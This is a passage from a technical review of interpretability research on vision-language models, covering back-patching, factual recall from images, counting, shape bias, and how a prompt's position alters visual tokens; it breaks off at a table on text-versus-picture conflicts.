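Parts with few components in common can still be interchangeable. To test this for the query part, Nikankin and colleagues exchanged it between the two circuits and averaged the faithfulness of the resulting circuits on text and on pictures:

$$\tfrac12\Big[F\big(c_L^{D}\cup c_{V}^{Q}\cup c_L^{G},\,T_L\big)+F\big(c_V^{D}\cup c_{L}^{Q}\cup c_V^{G},\,T_V\big)\Big]$$

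The superscripts stand for data, query and generation, and the subscripts for language and vision. The swap changes only which components keep their normal activity while the rest receive activity from the other prompt. The swap itself doesn't copy any activations. The researchers rescaled the results so that 0 corresponds to swapping in random components and 1 to the original circuit.

Exchanging the query parts or the generation parts had little effect on faithfulness in any task, but exchanging the data parts lowered it to the level of random components. By this measure, the models process questions and produce answers in much the same way for both forms, but process pictures and the equivalent text differently.

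If the textual query components work on picture prompts, the model has at least two sets of components that can process the question, and the search selected a different set for each form. Nikankin and colleagues call this redundancy. The circuits are therefore less separate than their low overlap suggests, and removing one set might do little harm if the other could take over.

### Back-patching

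If the two forms of the task diverge in the data part, the visual tokens may be represented in a way that the rest of the model can't use well. For each visual token, Nikankin and colleagues found the highest cosine similarity to any token of the equivalent text at the same layer, then averaged these values over the visual tokens. The similarity rose with depth in all three models, but it generally became high only after most of the picture's information had already moved to the later tokens.

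They tried to correct this with back-patching. They ran the prompt through the model once and recorded the visual tokens' states at a late layer. They then ran the prompt again, replacing the visual tokens' states at an earlier layer with the recorded ones. The question's tokens can then draw information from a more text-like version of the picture. They tried many pairs of layers, with windows of one, three or five layers, and reported the best combination for each model and task.

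On average, back-patching raised accuracy on the picture prompts by 4.6 points and closed 32% of the gap between pictures and text. The gain varied widely between tasks. The table shows the gain and the original gap for three tasks, in percentage points.

| Gain / original gap | Qwen2-VL 7B | Pixtral 12B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2.1 / 4.8 | 17.8 / 28.6 | 5.5 / 6.1 |
| Spatial ordering | 0.6 / 12.6 | 4.0 / none | 1.5 / 30.1 |
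| Factual recall | 0.3 / 5.4 | 2.4 / 38.4 | 1.8 / 14.2 |

Back-patching closed 44 to 90% of the gap in sentiment, but no more than 13% in factual recall and about 5% in spatial ordering where there was a gap. Some of the smaller gains could be luck, since each is the best result from many combinations of layers. The method also worked outside these tasks, raising accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs.

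Back-patching also gives the visual tokens extra processing, which might improve accuracy by itself. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the textual prompts, where the tokens are text from the start. In about 79% of cases, the gain was smaller than from back-patching the picture. The control is weaker evidence for tasks such as sentiment, where accuracy on text was already above 97% and could hardly rise. For factual recall in Qwen2-VL and Gemma, the control produced the larger gain more than half the time. Repeating the procedure usually lowered accuracy, so more processing doesn't help indefinitely.

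### A shared space for meaning

The gradual alignment of visual tokens with text fits a more general claim. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that a language model maps different kinds of input into one shared space in its middle layers, works on them there, and converts the result back near the end. They take the name from a theory in neuroscience, in which one region of the brain integrates meaning from the separate senses. In its simplest form, the hypothesis predicts that

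$$\cos\big(h(\text{picture}),h(\text{its caption})\big)>\cos\big(h(\text{picture}),h(\text{unrelated caption})\big)$$

where $h$ is the model's internal state at some layer. The same should hold for a sentence and its translation, or for a calculation in numerals and in words.

Much of the detailed evidence comes from text. Wu and colleagues compared representations of 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. True translations were more similar than mismatched pairs, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, the logit lens gave the English word for the next token a higher probability than the Chinese one from about layer 17 to layer 31. The similar meanings of the individual words could explain why the state for "5+3" was close to that for "five plus three", but not why it was also closer to "two plus six" than to expressions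 with a different value. Similarity tests with pictures and sound gave the same kind of result. Changing the shared representation through one kind of input also predictably changed the output for other kinds, so the models use this representation.

This doesn't conflict with the separate data circuits that Nikankin and colleagues found, because the hypothesis allows for separate processing on the way into the shared space. It is also a fairly weak claim about how well pictures and text align. If a picture of a cat had a cosine of 0.30 with "a cat" and 0.25 with "a truck", it would satisfy the inequality, yet the picture could still be too unlike the word "cat" for later layers to treat them alike. (The modality gap in CLIP is similar.)

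The alignment seems to be better for the task the model has to perform than for the input it receives. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, gave VLMs five text examples of a task, such as "Greece : Athens" for naming a country's capital. They took the model's state at the token just before the answer and called it a task vector. They then inserted this vector into a run that contained a picture but no instructions or examples.

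| Average accuracy on six tasks | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Text examples in the prompt | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| Image examples in the prompt | – | 18% | 43% |
| Task vector from text examples | 32% | 31% | 51% |

Always giving the most common answer in the examples would score 14%. The vector from text also worked better than one from image examples (20% in Mantis-Fuyu and 31% in Idefics2), possibly because the model must recognise each picture before it can work out the task. When the examples were in the prompt, the models often just described the picture, presumably because they had formed the task vector but failed to apply it. The transfer fails for some tasks. In LLaVA, for example, the vector did no better than always giving the most common answer when the task was to name an animal's young or a food's flavour.

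Luo and colleagues also took the vectors from the language models that LLaVA and Idefics2 were built on, before any training on pictures. These vectors were very similar to the VLMs' own, with cosines of 0.95 and 0.89, compared with 0.58 for mismatched pairs. They worked slightly better, with accuracies of 37% and 52%. So a VLM can use a function learned from text when it processes a picture. This agrees with the swap test, in which the parts that processed the question were interchangeable but the parts that processed the picture were not.

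### Recognising something and recalling a fact about it

Other studies suggest why factual recall gained little from back-patching. In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) asked each model only about celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos that it could name from the picture. LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 45.3% of questions correctly when given the name and 27.6% when shown the picture. For Qwen2-VL, the figures were 47.6% and 43.3%. A common mistake was to answer a question about someone's spouse or parent with the name of the person in the picture.

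Cohen and colleagues argue that the model identifies the subject so late that few layers remain for recalling the fact. They replaced all of LLaVA's visual tokens at one layer with those from a picture of something else. When they made the swap at any layer up to 14, the model always named the subject of the second picture. The original subject became the more likely answer only when the swap was at about layer 20 of 32 or later. The identity the model uses in its answer therefore comes mostly from the middle layers or later, even if some information about the subject moves earlier.

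Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, give a more specific explanation. When a language model reads a name, the MLPs in its early layers add facts about it to the name's tokens. If a VLM recognises what a picture shows only in later layers, those early MLPs can no longer add the facts. Of 14 VLMs, 11 answered fewer questions correctly from pictures than their language models did from text. For LLaVA-1.5 13B, accuracy was 44% from text and 28% from pictures, while for Gemma 3 12B it was 40% from both.

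Attribution patching showed that the language models relied on early layers at the name and on later layers at the last token. For pictures, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B used the same two places, but three LLaVA models used only the later one. The researchers measured this by adding noise to the picture's tokens, which Golovanevsky and colleagues had found could hide the role of LLaVA's middle layers. The researchers also used probes without noise, and the results were consistent with the patching. A probe on the question's tokens could identify the subject at every layer in Gemma and Qwen, but reliably only from the middle-to-late layers onward in the LLaVA models.

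For a causal test, Venhoff and colleagues took questions that a LLaVA model got wrong and its original language model got right. They copied the outputs of the language model's early MLPs, from its run on the name, into the LLaVA model's run on the picture. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when the outputs were copied to random positions, so about half of the benefit depends on the position. Back-patching corrected only 13%, perhaps because a late representation of the Eiffel Tower is already mixed with other information or in a form that the early MLPs can't use.

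One result from Cohen and colleagues doesn't fit this account well. They froze the visual tokens in two newer LLaVA models, so that layers up to 20 could read but not update them. With the tokens frozen as they entered the backbone, one model could still name almost half of the subjects and the other over 30%. If late recognition were the whole problem, the gap between names and pictures should have been smaller for subjects the model could identify with little processing. It was slightly larger, at about 18 points compared with 15 to 17 for the others. The identity may be present early in the visual tokens without reaching the question's tokens, where Venhoff and colleagues looked for it.

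The gap in factual recall that Nikankin and colleagues measured probably also arises because the models sometimes fail to recognise the person or landmark in the picture, which back-patching would not necessarily fix. In their test, Gemma 3 12B was 14 points worse with pictures and Pixtral 38 points worse. Venhoff and colleagues, who discarded pictures that the model failed to identify, found no gap for Gemma and a gap of only 5 points for Pixtral. The two tests used different questions, but recognition failures may account for much of the larger gap that Nikankin and colleagues found.

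If a model recognises the subject but can't connect it to the fact, writing the subject's name first should help. Venhoff and colleagues prompted the models to reason step by step before answering. This raised Pixtral 12B from 36% to 48%, slightly above its language model's 45% with the same kind of prompt. LLaVA-1.5 13B improved from 28% to 37%, but the 7B version dropped from 19% to 18%, often because its answers became less structured.

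### Counting objects and counting words

Counting shows that two processes can follow a similar pattern without being interchangeable. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) studied how models count repeated words in lists and shapes in simple pictures of one to nine shapes, mostly using Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The logit lens was unreliable for numbers, so they built a tool called CountScope. It copies a token's state into a placeholder in a short new prompt that asks how many items there are. The model's answer shows which count the state carries.

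For both lists and pictures, the models stored the count in the items, not in the question. Setting the picture's activations to zero lowered the probability of the right number by 0.65, while doing the same to the question lowered it by 0.05. For lists, the drops were 0.73 and 0.03. This limits what we can learn about counting from the swap test, because it matters less which components process the question's tokens if those tokens contribute little to the answer.

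In a list, each item encoded its place in the sequence, so the third "apple" decoded to 3 and the last to the total. When the researchers replaced the first items of a list with the last items of a longer one, the count at the next item continued from the longer list's total. The model therefore keeps a running count that each item updates. The pattern was similar but weaker in pictures. With up to five shapes, the probability that a shape's region decoded to its own place in the order ranged from 0.34 to 0.76. The models became less sensitive to the number of shapes above five, while the count in lists remained clear up to about ten.

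A picture's background patches, which have no equivalent in a list, also hold the count. In the largest pictures (10 × 10 patches), they gave the right total with a probability of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for patches that showed a shape. In the smallest pictures, which had little background, the patches that showed a shape were slightly more informative. The image encoder can combine information from the whole picture before the backbone receives it, which may be one reason why the data parts of the two counting circuits aren't interchangeable.

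The picture comes before the question, so the model has to build this count before it has been asked for one. That works for "How many shapes are there?", but if the picture contains cups, books and trees, the model would need to count each kind separately in advance or finish counting after reading the question. The experiments by Hasani and colleagues don't show which of these happens in a crowded photograph.

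A model that miscounts may still contain information about the quantity. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* uses pictures of Go boards with more stones than in the training examples. Linear probes could read the quantity from the visual part of the model even when the model's answers were wrong. Training may improve the steps that turn this information into an answer. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that a small amount of training on synthetic counting pictures can also improve other kinds of visual reasoning.

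### Which tasks align early and which late

The layers at which back-patching works best indicate roughly when text-like visual representations would be useful. In Gemma 3 12B, visual tokens resemble text through most of the backbone but not in the first layers. Counting, arithmetic and sentiment gained most from back-patching in Gemma, and the best results for these tasks came from inserting late states at layers 3 to 5. Alignment with text probably comes too late for them, although counting may need more processing rather than a closer match to text.

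For familiar people and objects, when alignment occurs depends more on the model than on the task. It occurs early in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL and late in the LLaVA models. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the difference to training, since Gemma 3 learned from pictures and text together and Qwen2.5-VL had far more multimodal training than the LLaVA models.

Spatial ordering shows the least sign of useful alignment. In Gemma, inserting the late states worked best at layer 24, but it raised accuracy by only 1.5 points out of a gap of 30. In the textual version, the order of the objects is the order of the words, while in a picture the model has to get it from position codes spread over many visual tokens. These tokens may never come to resemble an ordered list, however many layers process them.

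## How a text prompt changes the representation of a picture

The wording of a question can change which object a VLM identifies in a picture. Given the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, a model may answer "cat" or "elephant" depending on the wording. The prompt could alter the visual tokens themselves or only the information that later tokens take from them. Both mechanisms could produce the same answer, so the model's behaviour alone cannot show which one is responsible.

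### Shape against texture

The cat with elephant skin is an example from the cue-conflict test, a set of 1,280 pictures from 2019. Each combines the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another (80 pair two sources of the same kind, so researchers leave those out). Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

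If a model's answer matches the shape in 500 pictures, the texture in 300 and neither in 400, its shape bias is 500/800, or 62.5%, because answers that match neither are excluded.

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) ran this test on VLMs such as LLaVA-NeXT and GPT-4V.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| People told to ignore the shape | about 70% |
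| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 22% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | about 60% |
| VLMs choosing from a list of categories | 53–74% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1, lowest and highest with prompting | 49% and 72% |

Asking for the texture had more effect than asking for the shape, which usually changed little because the models already favoured shape when the prompt was neutral. To look for the extremes, Gavrikov and colleagues also had a language model write new prompts and told it how each one scored. InternVL-Chat 1.1's preference for shape varied by about 23 points across prompts, with little change in accuracy. The search used the test pictures, so the range could be narrower on new ones. Models with larger language backbones were no easier to steer.

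A prompt can switch an answer from shape to texture only if information about both reaches the language model. Texture information is unsurprising, since one late head in an open CLIP model responds mainly to texture. Gavrikov and colleagues also compared 11 VLMs with their own image encoders, used as zero-shot classifiers. The VLMs' shape bias ranged from 9.5 points lower to 7.4 points higher than their encoders'. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, and the comparison changes more than the language model, because zero-shot classification uses one vector for the whole picture, while LLaVA's language model receives a token for each patch.

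In the three VLMs that allowed this measurement, the probabilities of the shape answer and the texture answer were each nearly always close to 0 or 1. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most probable options in only 17.7% of cases. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that the encoder keeps both cues and the language backbone suppresses one. The suppression seems incomplete, though, because a runner-up picked at random from the other 15 categories would match the losing cue only about 7% of the time.

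### Newer measurements of shape bias

Later research casts more doubt on the reference values than on the steering. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in such pictures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. People may therefore favour shape partly because the textures are hard to recognise. The shape-bias ratio also doesn't measure how well a model does overall, since 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers give the same ratio as 80% and 20%.

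*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that erasing the texture from the background, but not from the object, raises the shape bias of unaltered models. The increase was as large as the one from training models on pictures with altered textures.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test that shows shape and texture in separate pictures. If $r_i$ is the rank that a model gives to the right category for picture $i$, its sensitivity to a cue is

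$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1{r_i}$$

By this measure, ResNet-50 has almost no preference between shape and texture. Texture accounts for 0.49 of its total sensitivity, whereas its texture preference on the older test is 0.77. Three OpenCLIP models all favoured shape significantly, while only one showed a significant preference on the older test. But the new test uses different categories for the two cues, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture, so some categories may be easier to recognise. It also measures how well a model uses each cue alone, not which one it follows when they conflict. Kim and colleagues tested image classifiers and encoders, so their results don't change the figures for prompting.

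Language can also affect this preference during training. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, trained image classifiers with help from frozen language models. One method makes the similarities between pictures resemble the similarities between descriptions of their categories:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=\frac1{N^2}\lVert S_v-S_l\rVert^2$$

$S_v$ contains the pairwise similarities of the $N$ pictures in a batch, and $S_l$ contains those of their descriptions. The other method passes the visual features through a frozen block of a language model. With both methods, the classifiers relied less on texture and more on shape when the two conflicted. The second method also adds a transformer block and uses a different optimiser, so its effect may not come from language alone.

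Unlike a prompt, this text acts only during training, as CLIP's captions do, so the classifier's preference for shape is the same for every user.

### What the causal mask allows

Whether a prompt can alter the visual tokens themselves depends mainly on where it stands. In the language backbone, attention runs only backwards. If $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d$ is the length of a key, a head computes

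$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}+M\right)V,\qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & j\le i\\ -\infty & j>i\end{cases}$$

The mask $M$ stops token $i$ from attending to any later token $j$. Suppose a picture has two patches, P1 and P2, and the prompt is "Count hearts". The table lists what each token can attend to.

| Token | Picture first | Prompt first |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | P1 | Count, hearts, P1 |
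| P2 | P1, P2 | Count, hearts, P1, P2 |
| Count | P1, P2, Count | Count |
| hearts | P1, P2, Count, hearts | Count, hearts |

When the picture comes before the prompt, no layer can carry information from the prompt into the patches. P2 can attend to P1, but P1 has no information from the prompt to pass on. The visual tokens are therefore the same for every prompt, so a model can compute them once and reuse them for many questions. Gemma 3 relaxes the causal mask within a picture so that P1 can also attend to P2, but neither can attend to text that follows the picture.

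LLaVA normally receives the picture before the prompt, so the visual tokens cannot attend to the prompt. A prompt about texture can therefore affect only what later tokens take from the picture, much as a caption in CLIP selects the direction along which a fixed image vector is measured. If the prompt comes first, the visual tokens can attend to it, and their representations can change.

### What a text prefix does to visual tokens

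In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested whether this change is useful. They took the value vectors that the attention heads of LLaVA-OneVision 7B compute from the visual tokens, and used them directly for perception tasks without asking the model for an answer. The RefCOCO task is to outline the object that a phrase describes, and the prefix was a caption of the picture. The SPair-71K task is to match points on two objects of the same kind, such as the left ears of two cats, and the prefix was the name of the object. The BDD-10K task is to label the regions of a street scene, and the prefix gave the time of day and road type. The scores are on different scales, but higher is always better.

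| Text before the picture | RefCOCO | SPair-71K | BDD-10K, city by day | BDD-10K, highway at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 46.1 | 69.7 | 63.4 |
| Relevant | 65.3 | 46.5 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Unrelated | 64.4 | 45.8 | 68.9 | 63.2 |
| Wrong object or scene | – | 44.9 | 68.5 | 62.1 |

A relevant prefix improved every score, an unrelated one about croissants and tea lowered them slightly, and a wrong one lowered them more, so the effect depends on what the text says. Only the improvement on night-time highways is large. Each figure is the result for the best head and layer, so gains of half a point are weak evidence. Liu and colleagues show that the representations change in a useful direction, but they don't identify what changes.

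### A direction that marks the relevant objects

In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) looked for specific changes in how Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B represent pictures. They always put the prompt before the picture. Most of their pictures showed three simple objects with different shapes and colours, such as a red heart, a green triangle and a blue cross. Each object covered exactly 4 × 4 visual tokens, so they knew which tokens belonged to it.

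They used three kinds of question: counting questions about how many shapes had some property, yes/no questions about whether any did, and spatial questions, such as which shape was above the green square. An object is a referent if the question is about it. For "How many shapes are red?", the red heart is the only referent.

Song and colleagues used a linear probe at each layer to tell, from an object's tokens, whether the question referred to that object. In Qwen, the probe's accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. Accuracy stayed at chance in every layer when they replaced the question with an empty prompt, a description of all the objects in the picture, or a description of objects that weren't there.

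These controls rule out the possibility that the probe predicts the label from the picture alone. They are less informative about the role of the question, because none of the replacement prompts identifies the object the original question was about, so no probe could have succeeded with them. In the counting and yes/no tasks, the probe might detect only that the prompt mentions a property of the object. The spatial task is better evidence because "Which shape is above the green square?" mentions neither the referent nor the object it has to be distinguished from, so the model must have determined which of the two the question refers to.

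To test whether the model uses this signal, Song and colleagues computed a reference direction. They ran the same picture with two prompts, one that made object $o$ a referent and one that didn't, and averaged the difference over many pictures:

$$r_l=\mathbb E\big[h_l(o\mid\text{referent})-h_l(o\mid\text{not a referent})\big]$$

Here $h_l(o)$ is the state of the object's tokens at layer $l$. They scaled $r_l$ to length one, then added or subtracted a multiple of it at the tokens of a chosen object in 15 successive layers. Adding it to a blue cross should make the model count the cross among the green shapes. For spatial questions, they subtracted it from the right object and added it to the object on the opposite side.

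In Qwen, this steering changed the answer as intended in about 60% of counting questions and nearly all yes/no and spatial questions. The tests included only questions the model had first answered correctly. Random vectors of the same length did worse in every task, although large ones sometimes turned "1" into "0" or "yes" into "no", probably by making an object unrecognisable. The researchers therefore kept the steering below the strength at which random vectors began to change answers. Changes from "1" to "2" or from "no" to "yes" are more convincing, because damage to an object is unlikely to make the model count it.

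A direction from one task usually worked in the others, which suggests that the model marks relevant objects in much the same way for different questions. The exception was the direction from spatial questions, which didn't transfer well to counting. Spatial questions in this experiment always had exactly one referent, so their direction may mark an object as the only relevant one rather than as one of several, but the experiments don't test this.

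Directions from the simple scenes also worked on photographs. When the prompt asked Qwen to name the objects to the left of a bottle, subtracting the direction from the objects on the left and adding it to a wine glass on the right made the model name the wine glass. The test used only 100 photographs, each with at most four objects, no two of the same kind, and the researchers had removed cluttered scenes by hand. Marking the correct object could be much harder in a crowd of similar ones.

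InternVL3 gave broadly similar results, but Song and colleagues changed the prompt pairs they used to find the direction. For Qwen, some pairs contrasted a property with its negation, such as "red" and "not red". In InternVL3, directions built partly from these pairs worked badly for counting and yes/no questions, so the researchers left those pairs out. The direction therefore depends somewhat on the prompts used to define it.

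### Strengthening the queried attributes

A prompt can also change how strongly the visual tokens represent an object's colour or shape, which Song and colleagues call attribute modulation. To measure it, they first needed a direction for each attribute. They took the average state $\mu_l^a$ of all objects with attribute $a$ in pictures without any prompt, subtracted the average $\mu_l$ of all objects, and scaled the result to length one:

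$$v_l^a=\frac{\mu_l^a-\mu_l}{\lVert\mu_l^a-\mu_l\rVert}$$

The dot product of an object's state with $v_l^a$ measures how strongly the state represents the attribute. For example, if the direction for red is (1, 0) and a prompt changes the state of a red heart from (3, 1) to (5, 1), the strength of "red" rises from 3 to 5.

The prompts were instructions to focus on either the shape or the colour of each object. Compared with a plain description of the picture, the shape prompt mainly strengthened the representation of each object's own shape, and the colour prompt mainly strengthened the representation of its own colour. The effect was larger for shape.

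Compared with the other prompt, the shape prompt also weakened the directions for shapes that weren't in the picture. The researchers interpret this as active suppression, but it may not require a separate mechanism. The six shape directions are all differences from the same average, so they add up to roughly zero, and a token that moves towards "heart" will tend to move away from the other five.

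The effect also occurred when the prompt didn't name any attribute. With two overlapping objects, asking only about the one in front or the one behind strengthened the directions for that object's colour and shape, while those for absent colours and shapes hardly changed. Spatial questions had the same effect on the object they referred to, but only in late layers, several layers after a probe could first identify that object. Song and colleagues suggest that the middle layers mark the relevant object and later layers then strengthen the representation of its attributes.

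To test whether the sharpening affects the answer, they froze the referent's tokens from a chosen layer onwards, so that later layers could read them but not update them. They measured the gap between the model's raw score for the referent's colour and its score for the other object's colour. Freezing reduced this gap whichever layer it started from, even in the last layers, where attribute modulation was strongest. The same was true for shape.

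Later processing of these tokens therefore makes the model more confident. But freezing the tokens stops all of that processing, not only attribute modulation, and gives later layers a state they would not normally receive. The gap can also shrink without changing the answer.

In a more specific experiment, Song and colleagues added or subtracted colour and shape directions at the tokens of either the referent or the other object. The gap changed much more when they did this at the referent. These directions can therefore control the answer. But the difference between the two locations may only reflect which tokens the model uses to produce the answer, so it doesn't show that the natural amplification is necessary.

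These results are good evidence that a prompt can change visual tokens in ways that affect the answer. It is less certain how general the two mechanisms are, because both models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, nearly all the evidence on attributes comes from flat coloured shapes, and the researchers measured only shape and colour. Nobody has yet used these methods to test whether a prompt about texture changes the visual tokens for a picture of a cat with elephant skin.

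### Better visual tokens, worse answers

Putting a text prompt before a picture usually hurts performance, even though a prompt can make visual tokens more relevant. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, measured how far the patches in Qwen3-VL 8B moved from their states when the model received the picture alone. With the question after the picture, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 rather than 1 because the system prompt still came before the picture. With the question first, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 for the most affected patches. In one example, patches that had decoded to "boy" and "running" instead decoded to "ahead" and "chase", which fitted the question of whether an adult was chasing a child.

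Putting the question first still lowered accuracy. On NaturalBench, which gives credit for a group of questions only if the model answers all of them correctly, Qwen3-VL scored 27.0% with the question first and 35.1% with it last. Three other models lost between 8 and 18 points, and LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything. Gemma 3 27B was the exception, scoring 23.2% with the question first and 22.6% with it last. It was both the largest model and the only one whose visual tokens attend to one another in both directions, so it is unclear which difference explains the exception.

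Abhinandan and colleagues argue that the last token can't make good use of a question when hundreds of visual tokens separate the two. In cases where only the question-first order led to a wrong answer, the last token's attention to the question peaked at 0.068, compared with 0.148 when the question came last. They also found that blocking the last token's attention to the question lowered accuracy only when the question came last, by 5.6 points, while blocking its attention to the picture lowered accuracy only when the question came first, by 9.6 points.

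This fits the causal mask, which lets whichever part comes second take in the part before it and pass on information from both. It is weaker evidence about why accuracy falls, because the two orders were almost equally accurate on the 250 questions used for blocking (57.6% with the question first and 58.8% with it last).

Putting the question both before and after the picture is a more direct test. The visual tokens are exactly the same as when the question comes only before the picture, but the last token also has a question nearby.

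| Qwen3-VL 8B | NaturalBench | Winoground | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question first | 27.0% | 22.3% | 81.1% |
| Question last | 35.1% | 31.8% | 83.4% |
| Question on both sides | 35.0% | 37.5% | 82.1% |
| Picture and question, both repeated | 37.4% | 40.3% | 83.8% |

On NaturalBench and Winoground, the second copy of the question recovered nearly all of the loss or more, so the altered visual tokens can't be the main cause of the loss on those benchmarks. On VQAv2, it recovered less than half. It is also unclear whether the altered tokens help. Adding a copy of the question before the picture to the question-last order raised accuracy by almost six points on Winoground, made no difference on NaturalBench and lowered the score slightly on VQAv2. Repeating the picture as well did best, but it nearly doubles the number of tokens. It also lets each patch in the second copy of the picture attend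 to the whole first copy, so the improvement may not come from the prompt.

Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, found the same problem in three models on three other benchmarks. InternVL2 8B, for example, scored 61.6% on MMStar with the picture first and 35.5% with the question first. Copying states from the picture-first run into the question-first run restored accuracy when done at a narrow band of middle layers, but did almost nothing at the early layers.

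They also repaired the problem by briefly training the model on each test question to move its question-first answer towards its picture-first answer. This raised InternVL2's score to 61.5%. Training any of the six bands of layers they tried recovered 25 to 26 points, so the success of training the middle layers is weak evidence about where the failure arises, though Gupta and Gandelsman take it as support for their patching result.

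The prompt's position matters even when the model doesn't write out an answer. In *Where the Image Sits*, Zhang (2026) read each model's choice from the probabilities of the option letters in seven VLMs and averaged the results over six datasets.

| Position of the picture | Accuracy | Choices that differ from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Before all the text | 70.8% | – |
| After the instruction | 70.9% | 4.2% |
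| After the question | 67.4% | 18.5% |
| After the options | 52.2% | 41.0% |

The effect of text before the picture therefore depends on what the text is. A general instruction there did no harm, but moving the question there, and especially the options, lowered scores a lot. With the picture last, scores fell by 3.5 to 37.6 points, depending on the model. Training probably explains some of this, since VLMs mostly learn from examples with the picture first. Consistent with this, Abhinandan and colleagues found that repeated pairs of picture and question worked better when the picture came first in each pair.

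### Image encoders that take the prompt as an input

Changing the order affects only the language backbone. In a standard VLM, the image encoder processes the picture without the prompt, and the backbone can't recover details the encoder has lost. Some designs therefore give the prompt to the encoder as well. InstructBLIP, an earlier VLM, gave it to the module between the encoder and the backbone, but not to the encoder itself.

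Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder*, let the patches attend to the question inside the encoder. A separate text model turns the question into vectors $Q_1,\dots,Q_L$, which join the patch vectors $I_1,\dots,I_N$ as input:

$$U=\mathrm{Encoder}\big([I_1,\dots,I_N,\,Q_1,\dots,Q_L]\big)$$

In every layer, the patches can attend to the question's vectors, but the question's vectors can't attend to the patches. For "What is the man leaning on?", a patch's representation can therefore include information from the words "man" and "leaning" while the encoder is still computing it. The VLM keeps only the first $N$ outputs as visual tokens.

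The researchers added this to VLMs with 1 and 3 billion parameters. For comparison, they gave the same models equal training on the same data without the question in the encoder. Adding the question raised average scores on their benchmarks by 1.5 and 1.3 points. Gains were largest for reading documents, with the smaller model's DocVQA score rising from 68.6% to 73.9%. These models received each picture as a single 448 × 448 tile, which makes small print hard to read. The original 1-billion-parameter model scored 90.7% with up to 36 tiles, so adding the question makes up for only part of the missing detail.

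The new encoder also did well when it received a generic query instead of the real question, so some of the improvement may come from training with questions rather than from receiving the specific question. Captioning improved little, as expected when every prompt asks for much the same thing.

Another approach is to let the prompt adjust the encoder's features without adding any tokens. *iGVLM* (2026) describes a VLM in which CLIP's text encoder summarises the instruction as one vector $c$. In each layer of a frozen CLIP image encoder, this vector sets how much to scale and shift the normalised features $\hat x$ of a patch:

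$$x'=\gamma_l(c)\odot\hat x+\beta_l(c)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each coordinate is multiplied by its own scaling factor. *AdaLoop* (2026) describes a related design for VLMs with Qwen, PaliGemma and LLaVA backbones, in which the image encoder processes the picture several times, with adjustments that depend on the question. At the start of training, these adjustments have no effect on the first pass, so the model begins with the encoder it already had.

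Both designs apply the same scaling and shift to every patch. A question about colour could strengthen colour features across the whole picture, rather like attribute modulation, but the adjustment alone can't single out one object. The encoder's attention would have to do that, using the adjusted features. In the design by Thirukovalluru and colleagues, patches attend to the question's words, so each patch can respond differently from the start. In all three designs, the encoder has to process the picture again for every new question, which the standard order avoids.

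## What happens when picture and text disagree

If a photograph shows a dog and its caption reads "A photo of a cat", a VLM receives two incompatible answers to the question of which animal it is. A picture of a blue strawberry creates a different conflict, because the competing answer, red, appears nowhere in the input. The model learned it in training. In both cases the answer shows which source won, and researchers can then look for the components responsible. (A misleading word inside the picture is another matter, since that conflict begins in the image encoder.)

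### How often a false text wins

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten VLMs on everyday photographs, documents, maths problems with figures, and web pages. For the first three tasks, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions for each question, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. The models received the picture and one description, with a warning that the text might contain errors. To measure bias, the researchers kept only the questions that a model answered differently from the picture alone and from the text alone, and computed

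$$\text{text preference}=\frac{n_{\text{text}}}{n_{\text{text}}+n_{\text{picture}}}$$

where $n_{\text{text}}$ and $n_{\text{picture}}$ count the answers that matched each source. The table gives the results for everyday photographs with false descriptions.

| | Accuracy, picture only | Accuracy with false text | Text preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
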